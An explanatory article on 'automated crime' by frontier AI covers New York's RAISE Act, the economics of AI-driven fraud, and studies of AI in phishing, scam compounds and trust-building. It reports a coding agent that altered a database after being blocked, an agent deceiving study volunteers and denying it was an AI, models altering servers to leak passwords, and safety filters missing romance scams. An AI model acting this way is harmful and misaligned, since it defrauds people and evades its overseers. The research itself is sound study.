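# Automated crime by frontier AI: why it is treated as a catastrophic harm and how it differs from ordinary cybercrime

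## What is automated crime?

Automated crime is conduct by an AI system, with little or no human involvement, that would be a crime if a person did it. The phrase comes from American debates about regulating the most capable AI models and spread with the campaign for New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. State Senator Andrew Gounardes's office wrote in a press release, *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (New York State Senate, 12 June 2025), that the bill required the largest AI developers to plan against "automated crime, bioweapons and other widespread harm and destruction".

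The bill itself, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), also grouped crime with weapons. It covered only disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did at least $1 billion of damage. A model had to cause the disaster either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or through its own criminal conduct. An agent that stole $500 would therefore have committed an automated crime, but not one the bill covered. Assemblymember Alex Bores, who wrote the bill with Gounardes, explained the narrow aim in an interview for Tech Brew's *New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety bill*. He said that he and his colleagues had other bills on deepfakes, data transparency and the workforce, and that this one dealt with a danger hardly anyone else was addressing.

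### Where the phrase came from

Bores picked up the phrase from Nathan Labenz, host of the AI podcast The Cognitive Revolution, who interviewed him for the episode *The RAISE Act*, published on 20 May 2025, about three weeks before the press release. Going through the kinds of harm in the bill, Labenz called the one after weapons "just automated crime". He had tested AI products for weaknesses, and his example was services that connect a language model to a telephone line. He had used them to clone the voices of Joe Biden, Donald Trump and Taylor Swift, and he said that a customer could have the model call any number and try to scam whoever answered. He thought the voices were not yet fully convincing but that the scheme would work some of the time. Bores replied that he had never phrased it that way and thought he would from then on. Later in the conversation he used the phrase to explain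 that the deaths in the bill had to come from automated crime or a weapon of mass destruction, not from accidents.

The draft then under discussion referred to crimes committed with limited human intervention. Bores wanted that limit because a determined person can manipulate a model into breaking some obscure law, and he did not want to hold developers responsible for that. He wanted to cover the easy case: "If I can just tell it to do a thing, it largely does it". The model also had to make a material difference, so instructions that anyone could find with an ordinary web search would not count.

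This is the plainest account of the idea from either sponsor, but Bores was speaking off the cuff, and the legislature later amended the bill. The version that passed in June required "no meaningful human intervention", which sounds stricter than "limited". Whether the bill should cover hacking was also unsettled. Bores told Labenz that it did not require developers to consider cyber risk, because that danger was already present and "maybe that ship has sailed". Ten weeks later, in the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes & AM Bores* (2025), the two sponsors listed "devastating cyberattacks" first among the dangers, followed by bioweapons and "severe financial crimes". The amended Act explicitly names cyberattacks.

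When the governor signed the bill on 19 December 2025, its sponsors' offices still described it as a safeguard against "automated criminal activity", among other severe risks (New York State Senate, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, 2025). The governor has since signed the final, amended version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). "Automated crime" is a political label, and prosecutors cannot charge anyone with it. The words appear neither in the 2025 bill, which uses the legal term "critical harm", nor in the definitions in the amended Act, which use "catastrophic risk".

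Many writers prefer the term "AI-enabled crime", and they usually mean something wider: any offence in which AI gave some help, even if a fraudster only had a chatbot correct his spelling. The sponsors used both senses. Gounardes's office cited a "global cybercrime network" and scams originating in Cambodia as examples of harm that American models had already done. In both cases people used AI for their own crimes, and nothing in the New York State Senate release suggests that a model ran either operation by itself.

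### Frontier models and AI agents

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Developers train it on enormous quantities of text and other data, adjusting billions of numbers inside it, called weights, to improve its outputs. "General-purpose" means that the same model can draft a letter, write software or answer a question about chemistry. Nobody has to build it specifically for fraud, because writing a persuasive false invoice takes the same ability as writing a real one.

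A law needs a boundary that a company can check, and legislators have mostly based it on the number of computing operations used to train a model. In the amended RAISE Act, the New York State Legislature set it at more than 10^26 operations. A single chip performing a quadrillion operations a second would need about 3,200 years to do that many, so developers use many thousands of chips at once. The 2025 version also required that the computing cost more than $100 million. It separately covered smaller models trained on a frontier model's outputs to give them similar abilities (a process called knowledge distillation), provided that this cost more than $5 million. Bores told The Cognitive Revolution that the distillation provision was largely a response to DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose cheaply trained models had drawn wide attention. He guessed that the bill would cover fewer than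 ten companies, or perhaps slightly more. The amended definition drops both the cost test and the distillation provision.

The count measures the size of a training run, which is only a proxy for what a model can do. A model below the threshold might still be capable enough to defraud an accounts department, and its developer would have no obligations under the Act.

A language model on its own only produces output, usually text, and a person then decides what to do with it. An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a program that runs code, so that it can take a series of actions towards a goal. The model receives the goal and produces an instruction for one of its tools. Ordinary software carries out the instruction and returns the result to the model, which then produces the next instruction. This repeats until the model reaches the goal or someone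 stops it. In Labenz's telephone scam, the tool is the phone line and the result is whatever the victim has just said. Because the model receives the result of every step, it can try another way when a step fails.

### Crimes against computers and crimes through computers

Cybercrime was an established category long before AI agents. Britain's Crown Prosecution Service divides it into two types in its guidance, *Cybercrime*. Cyber-dependent crimes can be committed only with computers, which are both the tool and the target. In a ransomware attack, for example, malicious software locks a victim's files and the criminal demands payment for their return. Cyber-enabled crimes are older crimes whose scale or reach computers increase. Email fraud is an example, and the prosecutors think cyber-enabled fraud may be the most common cybercrime.

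AI could automate either kind, but each requires different abilities. Someone who breaks into a network has to defeat its technical defenses, and can usually tell at once whether an attempt worked. A fraudster has to persuade a person, who may grow suspicious, ask a colleague or not reply. A model's skill at one is therefore only weak evidence that it is good at the other.

Automation is not new in cybercrime. The Crown Prosecution Service guidance describes worms, which copy themselves from computer to computer without any human action, and phishing emails sent in bulk. It also notes that most cybercriminals have fairly low skills and rely on tools and expertise from online criminal markets. A worm can do a great deal of damage, but its programmer decides in advance what it will do, so it fails against a defence the programmer did not foresee. An AI agent can examine the defence and try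 something else. In "automated crime", "automated" means that an agent chooses the steps and does not merely repeat them.

### Three degrees of human involvement

"Little or no human involvement" leaves a lot open. Cases become easier to compare once they are sorted by what the person contributes:

| | Who sets the criminal goal? | Who chooses and carries out the steps? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI-assisted crime | A person | A person, who uses AI for some of the work |
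| Delegated crime | A person | An AI agent |
| Undirected crime | Nobody | An AI agent |

These terms are descriptive, not statutory. Automated crime includes the delegated and undirected kinds but excludes the AI-assisted kind, in which a person still directs the crime.

In a false invoice scheme, a fraudster poses as a company's supplier and sends a bill, hoping the accounts department will pay it into an account she controls. She has to choose a company, find out whom it pays, write the invoice and deal with any questions. She then has to turn the stolen money into money she can spend, a step called the cash-out.

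In the AI-assisted version, she does most of this herself. She picks the company, reads up on its suppliers, and asks a chatbot to improve her wording and lay out the bill. When the accounts department writes back with a question, she decides what to answer. The AI may have saved her hours, but the scheme still stops if she takes a week off.

In the delegated version, she gives an agent an email account and the goal of getting false invoices paid, then leaves it to work. The agent chooses the companies, writes to them, answers their queries, drops those that seem to suspect fraud and tries others. She may never learn the victims' names, but she is still a fraudster in the ordinary sense because she wanted the money and started the scheme. Bores described this case, in which someone tells a model to do something and it largely does it.

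As an example of the undirected version, suppose a building firm gives an agent access to its billing system and tells it to raise the quarter's receipts. The agent finds that customers tend to pay small bills without checking them, and it starts billing them for work that nobody did. The customers lose money just as the other victims did, but no one at the firm wanted this or knew about it. Fraud depends on a person's dishonesty, so it is hard to say who committed it. This is why the legal definitions cover conduct that would be a crime if a human had done it.

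The building firm is invented, but small cases of agents doing things nobody had asked for were already familiar in 2025. Labenz told Bores about a friend's coding agent that was blocked from one approach, tried another, and altered a project's database, which annoyed the people who maintained it. The bill listed a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" among its possible safety incidents, and Labenz asked whether this was happening all the time. Bores said it might be, but that a developer would have to report an incident only if it raised the risk of a disaster on the bill's scale. Josh Gottheimer's office has since announced a House bill meant to let businesses and federal agencies see and stop dangerous agents inside their own networks (*Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents*, 2026).

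Real cases will not always fit one row of the table. If the fraudster approves every invoice before it goes out, she is directing the work when she reads each one and changes some, but she has effectively delegated it when she approves four hundred in an afternoon without reading them. A scheme can also combine degrees of automation, with an agent handling the correspondence while a person opens the bank accounts and cashes out the proceeds. The claim that "an AI carried out a fraud" therefore means little until we know which stages the AI handled and what people did in the others.

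### How it is said to differ from conventional cybercrime

People who treat automated crime as a separate problem say it differs from ordinary cybercrime in three ways. First, an AI agent carries out the steps, whereas conventional cybercriminals either act themselves or write out a program's moves in advance. Second, the crime can grow further without more people. A gang that wants to hold twice as many conversations with victims needs more members or more hours from the ones it has, while someone running agents could start more copies and pay for the computing. Third, the law addresses a different party. Britain's Computer Misuse Act and Fraud Act punish offenders, while the RAISE Act requires the company that trained the model, which may know nothing of the fraudster or her victims, to publish a safety plan and report serious incidents.

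## How does AI change the cost of committing crime?

Starting more copies of an agent pays off for a criminal only if each new target brings in more than it costs. A simple formula for her profit is:

N(rv − c) − F

N is the number of people or companies the criminal targets, and r is the share who pay. The net take per victim, v, is what she keeps from each payment after paying the people who help her move the money. The cost per target, c, covers the work she must do for each one, such as reading up on a company and answering its questions. F is the fixed cost of setting up, which does not depend on the number of targets.

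Suppose, using invented numbers, that one company in 200 pays in the false invoice scheme (r = 0.5%) and the fraudster keeps $400 each time. Each approach is then worth $2 on average. If she hires someone to research each company and handle the correspondence for $50, she loses $48 per approach, and contacting more companies increases her losses. If an agent does the same work for $0.50 of computing, and the invoices are no more convincing than before, the same share of companies pays and she makes $1.50 per approach. With fixed costs of $3,000, she breaks even at 2,000 companies and makes a profit beyond that.

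| Cost per target (c) | Average profit per approach (rv − c) | Share who must pay for her to break even (c/v) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $50 | −$48 | 12.5% |
| $5 | −$3 | 1.25% |
| $0.50 | $1.50 | 0.125% |
| $0.05 | $1.95 | 0.0125% |

These calculations assume that the agent works unsupervised. If she pays a helper $15 an hour to check its messages, six minutes per company adds $1.50 to the cost and eliminates the profit. So the saving depends heavily on whether she has delegated the scheme to AI or only has AI helping with it.

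### Scalable and targeted attacks

In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley gave an economic explanation for why so few internet users came to harm when so many neglected basic security. A scalable attack costs about the same however many people it targets, while a targeted attack takes some effort for each person. A scalable attacker therefore has no reason to be selective. According to Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, Herley said when he presented the paper that "you attack everyone as often as possible". A targeted attacker can't reach as many people, so she needs victims who are worth much more than average and a way to identify them. Such victims are rare, since Herley put the share of Americans with above-average wealth at under 2%, and he argued that attacking anyone else would lower her returns.

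*Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) formally defines the distinction. If C(N) is the cost of attacking N users, an attack is scalable when C(2N) is much less than 2C(N), and targeted when the cost is proportional to N. In the profit formula, the total cost is F + cN, where F is the fixed cost and c is the cost per target. If F is $3,000 and c is $50, the fraudster spends $53,000 to approach 1,000 companies and $103,000 to approach 2,000, which is nearly double. If c is $0.50, she spends $3,500 to approach 1,000 companies and $4,000 to approach 2,000.

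Bulk phishing emails, viruses and worms are scalable. Herley counted an attack as targeted if it used any knowledge of the victim, even just the name of their dog to guess a password. Some crimes begin as one kind and turn into the other. In the "Nigerian prince" scam, the first email goes to millions of people, but the scammer then has to hold a long personal conversation with anyone who replies. Herley thought only a minority of attack types were scalable, and that even these attracted defenders and rivals, because an attack that reaches millions of people is easy to notice.

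Effort per target also forces a criminal to choose targets well. At $50 a company, the invoice fraudster needs one company in eight to pay, but only one in 200 will. She has to find some visible sign, perhaps a company's size or trade, that marks out the likely payers. Herley's approximation for how good the sign must be is T/d, where T is the success rate she needs and d is the share of the population who would pay. Dividing 12.5% by 0.5% gives 25, so the sign has to be about 25 times as common among companies that would pay as among the rest. Even a positive mammogram, by figures Herley cited, is only about 14.5 times as common among women with breast cancer as among women without it. The fraudster can usually reach the success rate she needs only by approaching the few companies that fit best, and so missing most of those that would have paid. At $0.50 a company, she needs only one in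 800 to pay, so she no longer has to choose, because one in 200 would pay even if she picked names at random.

Agents lower the cost per target of such an attack enough to make ordinary people and small businesses worth attacking. The attack still isn't scalable in Herley's strict sense, because every conversation uses some computing. But if Herley was right that most people escaped because they weren't worth individual effort, many of them will lose that protection.

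### Tailored attacks on ordinary victims

In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and two universities, argued that hackers have had to choose between depth (great effort against one valuable target, such as a bank) and breadth (the same crude attack on millions of targets). They expected language models to let hackers have both at once. They assumed the attacker was a moderately well-funded gang that wants money, because they thought government hackers already had the resources they needed and would gain little from the models of the time.

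A toy model of criminal profit multiplies the profit from each victim by the number of victims, then subtracts the cost of finding a weakness and learning to exploit it. One way AI could raise the total is by getting more out of each victim. Ransomware works on many victims because nearly everyone wants their files back, but someone with a backup can refuse to pay. The same person might pay much more to keep a private message secret. Finding that message used to require reading through the victim's computer, and no gang could afford to do that for thousands of people.

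Carlini and colleagues tested whether a language model could find sensitive information by reading half a million emails from about 150 employees of Enron, the American energy company. The emails have long been public. A conventional scanning tool found slightly more than 300 passwords, and just under 70% of the items it flagged were correct. A language model found over 600, with more than 95% correct, but cost roughly $60 to $100 for the whole collection, compared with $1.50 for the scanning tool. The group then gave a stronger model all of each employee's emails together and asked it to describe everyone that person wrote to. From one man's emails, it correctly worked out that he was having an affair with a colleague. No keyword search would have found this, because it required comparing how he wrote to two women. Running that model on the whole collection would have cost several thousand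 dollars.

AI can also cut the fixed cost, F, so that a scheme pays with fewer victims. A program with 10,000 users is easier to break into than one with 10 million, but not a thousand times easier, so human attackers mostly leave obscure software alone. Security researchers tend to ignore it too, so its flaws stay unfixed. Carlini and colleagues had a model examine 200 browser extensions (small add-ons for a web browser), each with fewer than 1,000 users. It reported 54 possible flaws, of which the researchers confirmed 19, three of them severe. The computing cost $270, or $90 per severe flaw, not counting the time the researchers spent checking. They judged this unprofitable for a criminal, because companies with millions of users were paying an average of only $501 for reports of the same type of flaw.

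In other tests the model had to act as well as read. Carlini and colleagues built five web servers on different software and gave an agent access to them. With the same instructions each time and no further help, the agent altered all five so that they passed on users' passwords. A programmer could do this to any one server, but a single conventional program that did it to all five would be very hard to write, because each handles logins differently. In a separate test, the same model navigated a bank's website and ordered a $500 transfer, using about $3 of computing, while a researcher relayed its commands by hand. In practice the theft would have failed, because the bank asks customers for a second confirmation before they pay someone new.

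Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that some of their attacks were still too expensive to use widely. Their argument relied on falling prices. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, was better at spotting passwords than the original GPT-4 and cost less than a hundredth as much. Those prices are from late 2024 and early 2025, so they are a poor guide to what a criminal would pay now. The tests do show which costly work a model can take over, but they didn't measure criminals' profits or test whether victims would pay.

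The group also argued that a model's mistakes matter less in crime than in most work. If a tenth of attempts fail because the model reported a flaw that does not exist, the attacker loses about a tenth of the value. This argument is convincing for a search through obscure software, where a failed attempt usually wastes only computing time, but less convincing for fraud. Carlini and colleagues themselves noted that when malicious software writes to a victim's contacts, one suspicious recipient can warn the victim and spoil the whole attack.

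### What does not get cheaper

Herley concluded that the supply of "money mules", not stolen passwords, limited theft from bank accounts. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so thieves recruit mules, often people who don't know what they are part of, to receive a reversible transfer and send the money on in a form that can't be reversed. A mule is good for one or two payments before the transfers start being reversed. Prices at the time fit this view. Stolen bank logins sold for a tiny fraction of the balances behind them, and access to a thousand hacked computers in rich countries sold for only about $100 to $180. AI that steals ten times as many passwords would mostly add to the surplus of stolen passwords.

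The classic evidence for such a bottleneck comes from email spam. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) describes the group's 2011 study of the spam trade in counterfeit medicines, luxury goods and software, which found that three banks handled the card payments for over 95% of the spam studied. Spammers could easily replace most of what they used. A new web address, for example, took minutes to get and cost a few dollars. Finding a new bank took weeks, and losing the old one could also cost them perhaps hundreds of thousands of dollars, because banks that accepted such risky customers commonly held back 10% of their takings for three to six months.

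In 2011 the group could only guess that cutting off the banks would work. Brand owners and card networks then tried it. Investigators bought counterfeit goods to identify the bank taking the payment, then complained to the card network, which told the bank to act or face fines. McCoy and colleagues followed 40 sales networks for two years during these efforts and found that a concentrated campaign devastated credit card sales of counterfeit software. A less careful campaign against online pharmacies did less damage, though some networks closed and others turned to riskier ways of taking payment. Spammers could still send as many emails as they liked, but they had trouble collecting the money.

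A cap on cash-out is easy to add to the profit formula. Suppose the invoice fraudster can cash out at most K payments before the banks close her accounts. Since rN companies pay, she gains nothing by approaching more than K/r of them. Putting N = K/r into the formula gives:

K(v − c/r) − F

She spends c/r to find one company that pays. With K at 100 and r at 0.5%, she should stop at 20,000 companies. At $0.50 per company, she spends $100 for every one that pays and makes $30,000 before fixed costs. If computing became ten times cheaper, her profit would rise only to $39,000, and if it were free, to $40,000. Doubling the number of payments she can cash out would double her profit. Once agents are this cheap, she has more to gain from recruiting mules than from a better model. She could also use AI to pursue bigger payments, as in Carlini and colleagues' blackmail example. That works if the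 limit is on the number of transfers, but not if it is on the total sum her launderers can handle.

Launderers have recently expanded, however. Criminals laundered an estimated $82 billion of cryptocurrency in 2025, up from $10 billion in 2020, according to figures from the tracing company Chainalysis in The Record's *Chinese money launderers moved more than $16 billion of illicit crypto*. Chinese-language networks handled about a fifth of it, or $44 million a day. They advertise on the messaging service Telegram and use marketplaces that offer escrow, which lets thieves and launderers do business without having met. Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) reported that these networks had grown from a handful of active cryptocurrency wallets to nearly 1,800 within a few years. These figures give no evidence that AI caused the growth. But a fraudster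 with cheap agents can hire the same launderers as everyone else, so K may be much higher for her than it was for the thieves Herley described.

Infrastructure is another cost. An agent that contacts thousands of people needs email accounts, phone numbers and internet addresses that don't give it away, and providers try to limit how many anyone can get. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), a study of criminals' online forums, reports a marked rise during 2026 in discussion of phone farms, which are racks of real mobile phones that let one operator pass for many ordinary users. An operator who uses a language model to write the messages still has to buy the phones.

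Victims' attention is also limited. In a talk summarised by TV Worldwide, Herley said that attackers who know nothing of one another compete for the same victims and reduce one another's returns. In the formula, this lowers r. If accounts departments receive so many false invoices that only one in 1,000 pays, an approach is worth $0.40, and the fraudster loses money even if it costs only $0.50. A single gang with cheap agents might do very well for a time, but the agents would be worth less to each gang once every gang had them.

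### What criminals have done with it so far

Hughes and colleagues studied how far criminals had adopted AI and described two extremes. In the "Stand-Alone Complex", named after a Japanese science fiction series, one person buys a "crime gang in a box" whose AI agents do most of the work. In "vibercrime", criminals use AI to help with coding and office chores, but their business changes little. The second name comes from "vibe coding", which means describing a program in plain language and letting a model write it.

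The researchers used a keyword search of a Cambridge University archive, which holds more than 100 million posts on criminal forums. They found 97,895 discussions that mentioned AI and had started between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and December 2025. Two of the researchers closely analysed 3,203 of these. They had picked 600 at random, half of them spread across topics, and a language model had picked the rest as being about AI coding. About a fifth of the model's picks were unrelated to AI coding. One researcher also read over 20,000 more discussions. They later extended the data to July 2026, which brought the total to 175,290 discussions, and read a further 575.

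The researchers found plenty of interest in AI but little sign that it had changed most kinds of cybercrime. Nobody credibly described using a model to find a new software flaw. Up to the end of 2025, there was almost no discussion of agents that could run the logistics of a criminal business, and the researchers found no one selling agents to manage servers, spread malicious software or cash out. Criminals had adopted AI mainly where they already automated heavily and earned little from each victim or page view. They filled websites with machine-written text to collect advertising money, ran fake social media accounts, and used generated messages, pictures and voices in romance scams. Even these schemes took a lot of human work. One forum member said that others had left an AI to handle all their messages to victims, but that a complicated question was enough to expose it.

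Hughes and colleagues gave several reasons. Technical skill seldom held these criminals back, because they could already buy or copy ready-made scripts. These were nearly free, so AI couldn't make them much cheaper. The safeguards that developers build into their models also hindered criminals. From late 2024, users complained that ways around them were hard to find and often stopped working within a week. Several markets were also saturated. Romance scammers said that people had become warier of automated messages, and that some potential victims now turned to chatbots for company instead. The researchers' main advice to governments and companies was not to panic.

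In the first half of 2026, forum members began using AI seriously for coding, mostly Anthropic's Claude, just as legitimate programmers were doing. They also used agents, mainly for dull administrative work and for running fake accounts. They did not report a jump in income. A typical poster announced that he had finished a program with AI's help, then complained that he couldn't make money from it.

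This fits the idea that cheaper labour runs into other limits, but it is weaker evidence against Carlini and colleagues than it first appears. Much of what the forum study found concerns skill, namely that beginners did not become competent hackers. Carlini and colleagues were mostly concerned with the labour needed for attacks that a competent gang already knows how to make but can't afford to repeat for every victim. The most relevant evidence on labour comes from romance scams, where long conversations are the main expense and criminals did adopt AI. Some used it to talk to more people at once. Others used it to give fewer victims a more convincing performance, which makes sense if willing victims are scarce.

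Forums that anyone can join are also a poor place to look for the most capable criminals. Hughes and colleagues accepted that they could not see closed groups or the larger gangs, and thought that deepfake fraud against companies probably came from more professional groups. Part of the trade may also have moved to Telegram and similar services, where the Chinese-language launderers already advertise. They argued, however, that if AI were transforming crime elsewhere, someone would by now be selling the tools or writing guides for forum members. That inference is fair for mass-market products but weaker for a gang that has built a profitable agent for itself, since selling it would create competitors. The forums may also lag. Hughes and colleagues thought that new criminal markets would probably appear once ordinary businesses had learned to run agents without supervision.

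Payment records cover some of the criminals who don't talk on forums, and they suggest that AI has made more of a difference. Chainalysis compared cryptocurrency scams that had visibly paid sellers of AI tools with scams that had not. The first group took an average of $3.2 million per operation and made 35.1 transfers a day, compared with $719,000 and 3.89 for the second, according to The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud*. The outlet explained that gangs had needed trained staff to talk to each victim for weeks, which limited how many victims they could handle, and that AI had removed this limit. Chainalysis was more cautious, writing of higher efficiency and "potentially broader victim reach" in a passage quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Impersonation Fraud Drives Record $17bn in Crypto Losses*.

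Scams with AI links had about nine times the activity of those without, but only 4.5 times the revenue. If both groups ran for similar periods, each transfer brought in about half as much, as one would expect if AI had made conversations cheap enough to pursue victims for smaller sums. But the gangs that buy AI tools may already have been larger, with more staff and better launderers. Gangs that used an ordinary chatbot subscription would presumably also count as having no AI link, which makes the comparison less reliable. Following the same gangs from before they bought the tools would be a much better test.

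## How much of a fraud can AI carry out?

A long confidence fraud has five stages: finding people who might pay, making first contact, building trust, asking for money and collecting it. In a romance-investment scam, for example, a stranger strikes up a friendly conversation by text message, keeps it going for weeks or months, and then recommends a fake cryptocurrency investment. Many frauds are much quicker. Nearly two-thirds of scam victims pay within 24 hours of first contact, according to a Bloomberg report cited in PYMNTS's *Scamming Becomes $422 Billion Business With AI Assistance* (2026). The long version is still useful for judging what AI can take over, because it separates tasks that a quick fraud combines in a few messages. Researchers have tested AI on the stages one at a time, with different models and on different people.

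### Who does the work in a scam compound

Romance-investment scams are a large industry in Southeast Asia, where criminal groups run them from guarded compounds. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025 for *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025). Of these, 115 were low-level workers, mostly survivors of human trafficking, and 30 had other roles, such as team leader, money launderer or AI specialist.

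The insiders described a strict division of labour. Low-level workers follow scripts and playbooks to choose targets, send the first messages and keep the conversations going. Once a victim trusts them, they must hand the conversation to a senior specialist, who persuades the victim to invest. In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% worked on first contact and trust-building. The other 13% handled the investment stage, management, laundering and technical systems. The paper's abstract gives 87% as the share of scam labour in general, but the figure is a headcount from this one division. It is also the share of jobs that AI might be able to do, not the share it has taken.

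From late 2024 the researchers also asked about AI, and all 34 insiders they interviewed after that said ChatGPT was part of their daily work. Workers used it to translate messages, improve their tone and draft replies. Fewer than 35% described experiments that went further, such as having one worker answer several victims at once, and nobody reported AI handling the whole trust-building stage. Insiders said trafficked workers still cost less than the models. *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* (Greenberg, 2026, WIRED) reports that the gangs also collect ransoms for some of these workers.

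OpenAI's *Romance-baiting scam* (2025) describes how the company banned accounts, apparently in Cambodia, that had used ChatGPT to translate and write short messages for such a scam. SmarterArticles' *The AI Fraud Factory* (2026) reports that at a security conference in August 2026, TD Bank investigator Eric Huber demonstrated software that drafts replies to victims. He stressed that it helps a worker do the scamming and does not automate it. Both are examples of AI-assisted crime, since a person still runs each conversation.

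### How much help models give a fraudster

Compound workers mostly wanted help with language. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026), from the AI Security Institute, a British government body, tested how much models would help with the rest of a fraud. With advice from police and policy experts, the researchers wrote scenarios for three crimes, which were a romance scam, the impersonation of a chief executive, and identity theft. They split each crime into six stages, from planning to reaching more victims, and wrote two questions per stage. The 12 questions in each conversation stayed the same whatever the model answered. The user admitted the criminal purpose in one version and gave an innocent reason in another.

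The group tested 14 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Meta, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4. Two were "uncensored", meaning someone had retrained them to stop refusing harmful requests. Another model, GPT-4.1, graded 20,088 answers on a six-point scale, where a four meant a criminal could use the material immediately.

On this scale, 88.5% of answers scored one or two, meaning a refusal or generic information, and only 5.6% scored four or more. Among answers from the uncensored models, 22.5% scored four or more. Giving an innocent reason for the request raised the average score by 0.86 points, but usually not enough to make the answer usable. On a separate scale for information, about two-thirds of answers offered no more than experts would expect from a basic web search.

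These results are fairly reassuring about a casual fraudster using a commercial model from 2025. But the test used fixed questions, while a determined fraudster would rephrase his when they failed, and the group tried only simple ways around the safeguards. Both uncensored models were also small, so their higher scores reflect fewer refusals more than greater ability. The group did not test a much more capable model with its safeguards removed. The test also didn't cover delegated crime, because the models only answered questions and never dealt with a victim.

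### Finding targets and making contact

The best evidence on the first two stages comes from trials of phishing emails, which try to get the recipient to click on a harmful link. A phishing email can lead to a break-in as well as a fraud, but writing a good one takes the same preparation as opening a confidence fraud, because in both cases the criminal has to learn something about a stranger and write a message the stranger will respond to.

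*Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial, first released in 2024, of an AI tool that looked up each participant online, wrote them a personal email and sent it. The tool's emails got as many clicks as emails from human experts, and its profiles of the participants were accurate in 88% of cases. But the trial split 101 people into four groups of only about 25 each, so the true click rate for the AI's emails could easily be anywhere between 35% and 73%.

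*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports a far larger trial on 7,741 employees of a German university, run as part of its security training. Given only email addresses, the researchers' software found public information for about half of the employees. Small models running on the researchers' own hardware turned this information into profiles and then emails.

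| Type of email | Clicks, Heiding and colleagues | Clicks, Czybik and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control or generic | 12% | about 4% |
| Personalised by AI | 54% | 10.0% |
| Personalised by a person | 54% | 24.2% |
| Personalised by AI with human help | 56% | not tested |

In the larger trial, a human expert clearly did better than the AI, although only 99 of the expert's emails arrived. Czybik and colleagues concluded that AI personalisation almost tripled the click rate compared with generic emails. That probably overstates the effect, because most of the generic emails went to staff with no public information, who may simply click less. In the small control groups of staff who did have public information, 3.3% to 7.6% of recipients clicked on generic emails, or about 6% on average, so personalisation less than doubled the rate. Staff with the longest profiles clicked on only 6.3%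 of the AI's emails, compared with over 12% for the others, apparently because the models strayed from the facts when given more of them.

The AI's advantage was its cost. The human expert spent seven minutes on each email, or about 29 minutes of skilled work per click, while the AI's emails cost about three cents each, or 30 cents per click. In the profit formula, using the AI greatly reduces the cost per target but also lowers the success rate, and a criminal with thousands of addresses would gladly accept that tradeoff.

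Click rates in a real attack could be higher or lower. The university had told its staff that an exercise was coming, which probably made them more careful, but it had also set its spam filter to let the emails through. The filter setting may not have mattered much, since the filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails when the researchers tested it.

### Building trust

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether an AI agent could build trust by itself. They recruited volunteers, mainly through a university, for what they called a study of how people form relationships online. Each volunteer texted with two partners for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. One partner was a person with six hours of training in scammers' methods. The other was an agent that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet for conversation, GPT-4o mainly for summaries and management, and software that made its messages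 resemble a person's. The volunteers didn't know that either partner was an AI, and all conversations stayed platonic. Of the 32 people who enrolled, 22 finished.

The volunteers then rated how much they trusted each partner on a five-point scale. The AI averaged 3.78 and the humans 3.31, according to Greenberg. If volunteers had trusted both equally, a gap this large would have appeared by chance less than 1% of the time (p = 0.007). The difference was clearest for emotional trust. For reliability, the AI's lead may have been chance (p = 0.076). The volunteers also sent the AI most of their messages.

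On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Ten volunteers (46%) installed the one the AI recommended, and four (18%) installed the one the human partners recommended. The AI recommended a productivity app and the humans a puzzle game, because two identical requests would have made the volunteers suspicious. Some of the difference may come from the apps, and a gap of six people is too small to show how much better the AI was.

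Greenberg reported that only one volunteer worked out unprompted that a partner was an AI. Others had doubts, but nearly all of them accepted the agent's denials. Once the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified which one. The researchers put this down to hindsight and compared the volunteers to scam victims who see the warning signs only afterwards.

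The trial is good evidence that a model from early 2025 could keep up a believable friendship for a week. It is much weaker evidence that AI beats professional scammers, because the human partners had only two days of training and professionals have months of practice. The volunteers had also agreed to chat every day, so the trial didn't measure how many strangers would answer the first message or lose interest by the third day. It also didn't test whether an agent can stay consistent for months. On the other hand, the volunteers were probably more familiar with technology than typical victims, and models have improved since.

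Friendly conversation also gives a developer's safeguards little to detect. Gressel and colleagues generated 250 week-long romance-scam conversations that stopped before any request for money, and ran them through three commercial filters. None of the three correctly identified any of the romance scams, although one of them, Meta's Llama Guard 3, caught 97.6% of a comparison set of tax scams. The few alarms were for the wrong reasons, such as labeling teasing as harassment.

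Anthropic told Greenberg that the study had used a model it no longer offers, and that its newer Claude Opus 5 had responded appropriately in 97% of simulated romance-scam conversations. The researchers replied that this figure probably covered whole scams, including the request for money. In the compounds, a different person already takes over to ask for the money, so a model that did only the earlier work would never handle the part that looks criminal.

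### Voices and faces

Criminals also use AI to impersonate people by voice and video. Gressel and colleagues asked insiders about AI, and at least three-quarters of those asked described synthetic media, such as brief face-swapped video calls to reassure a victim.

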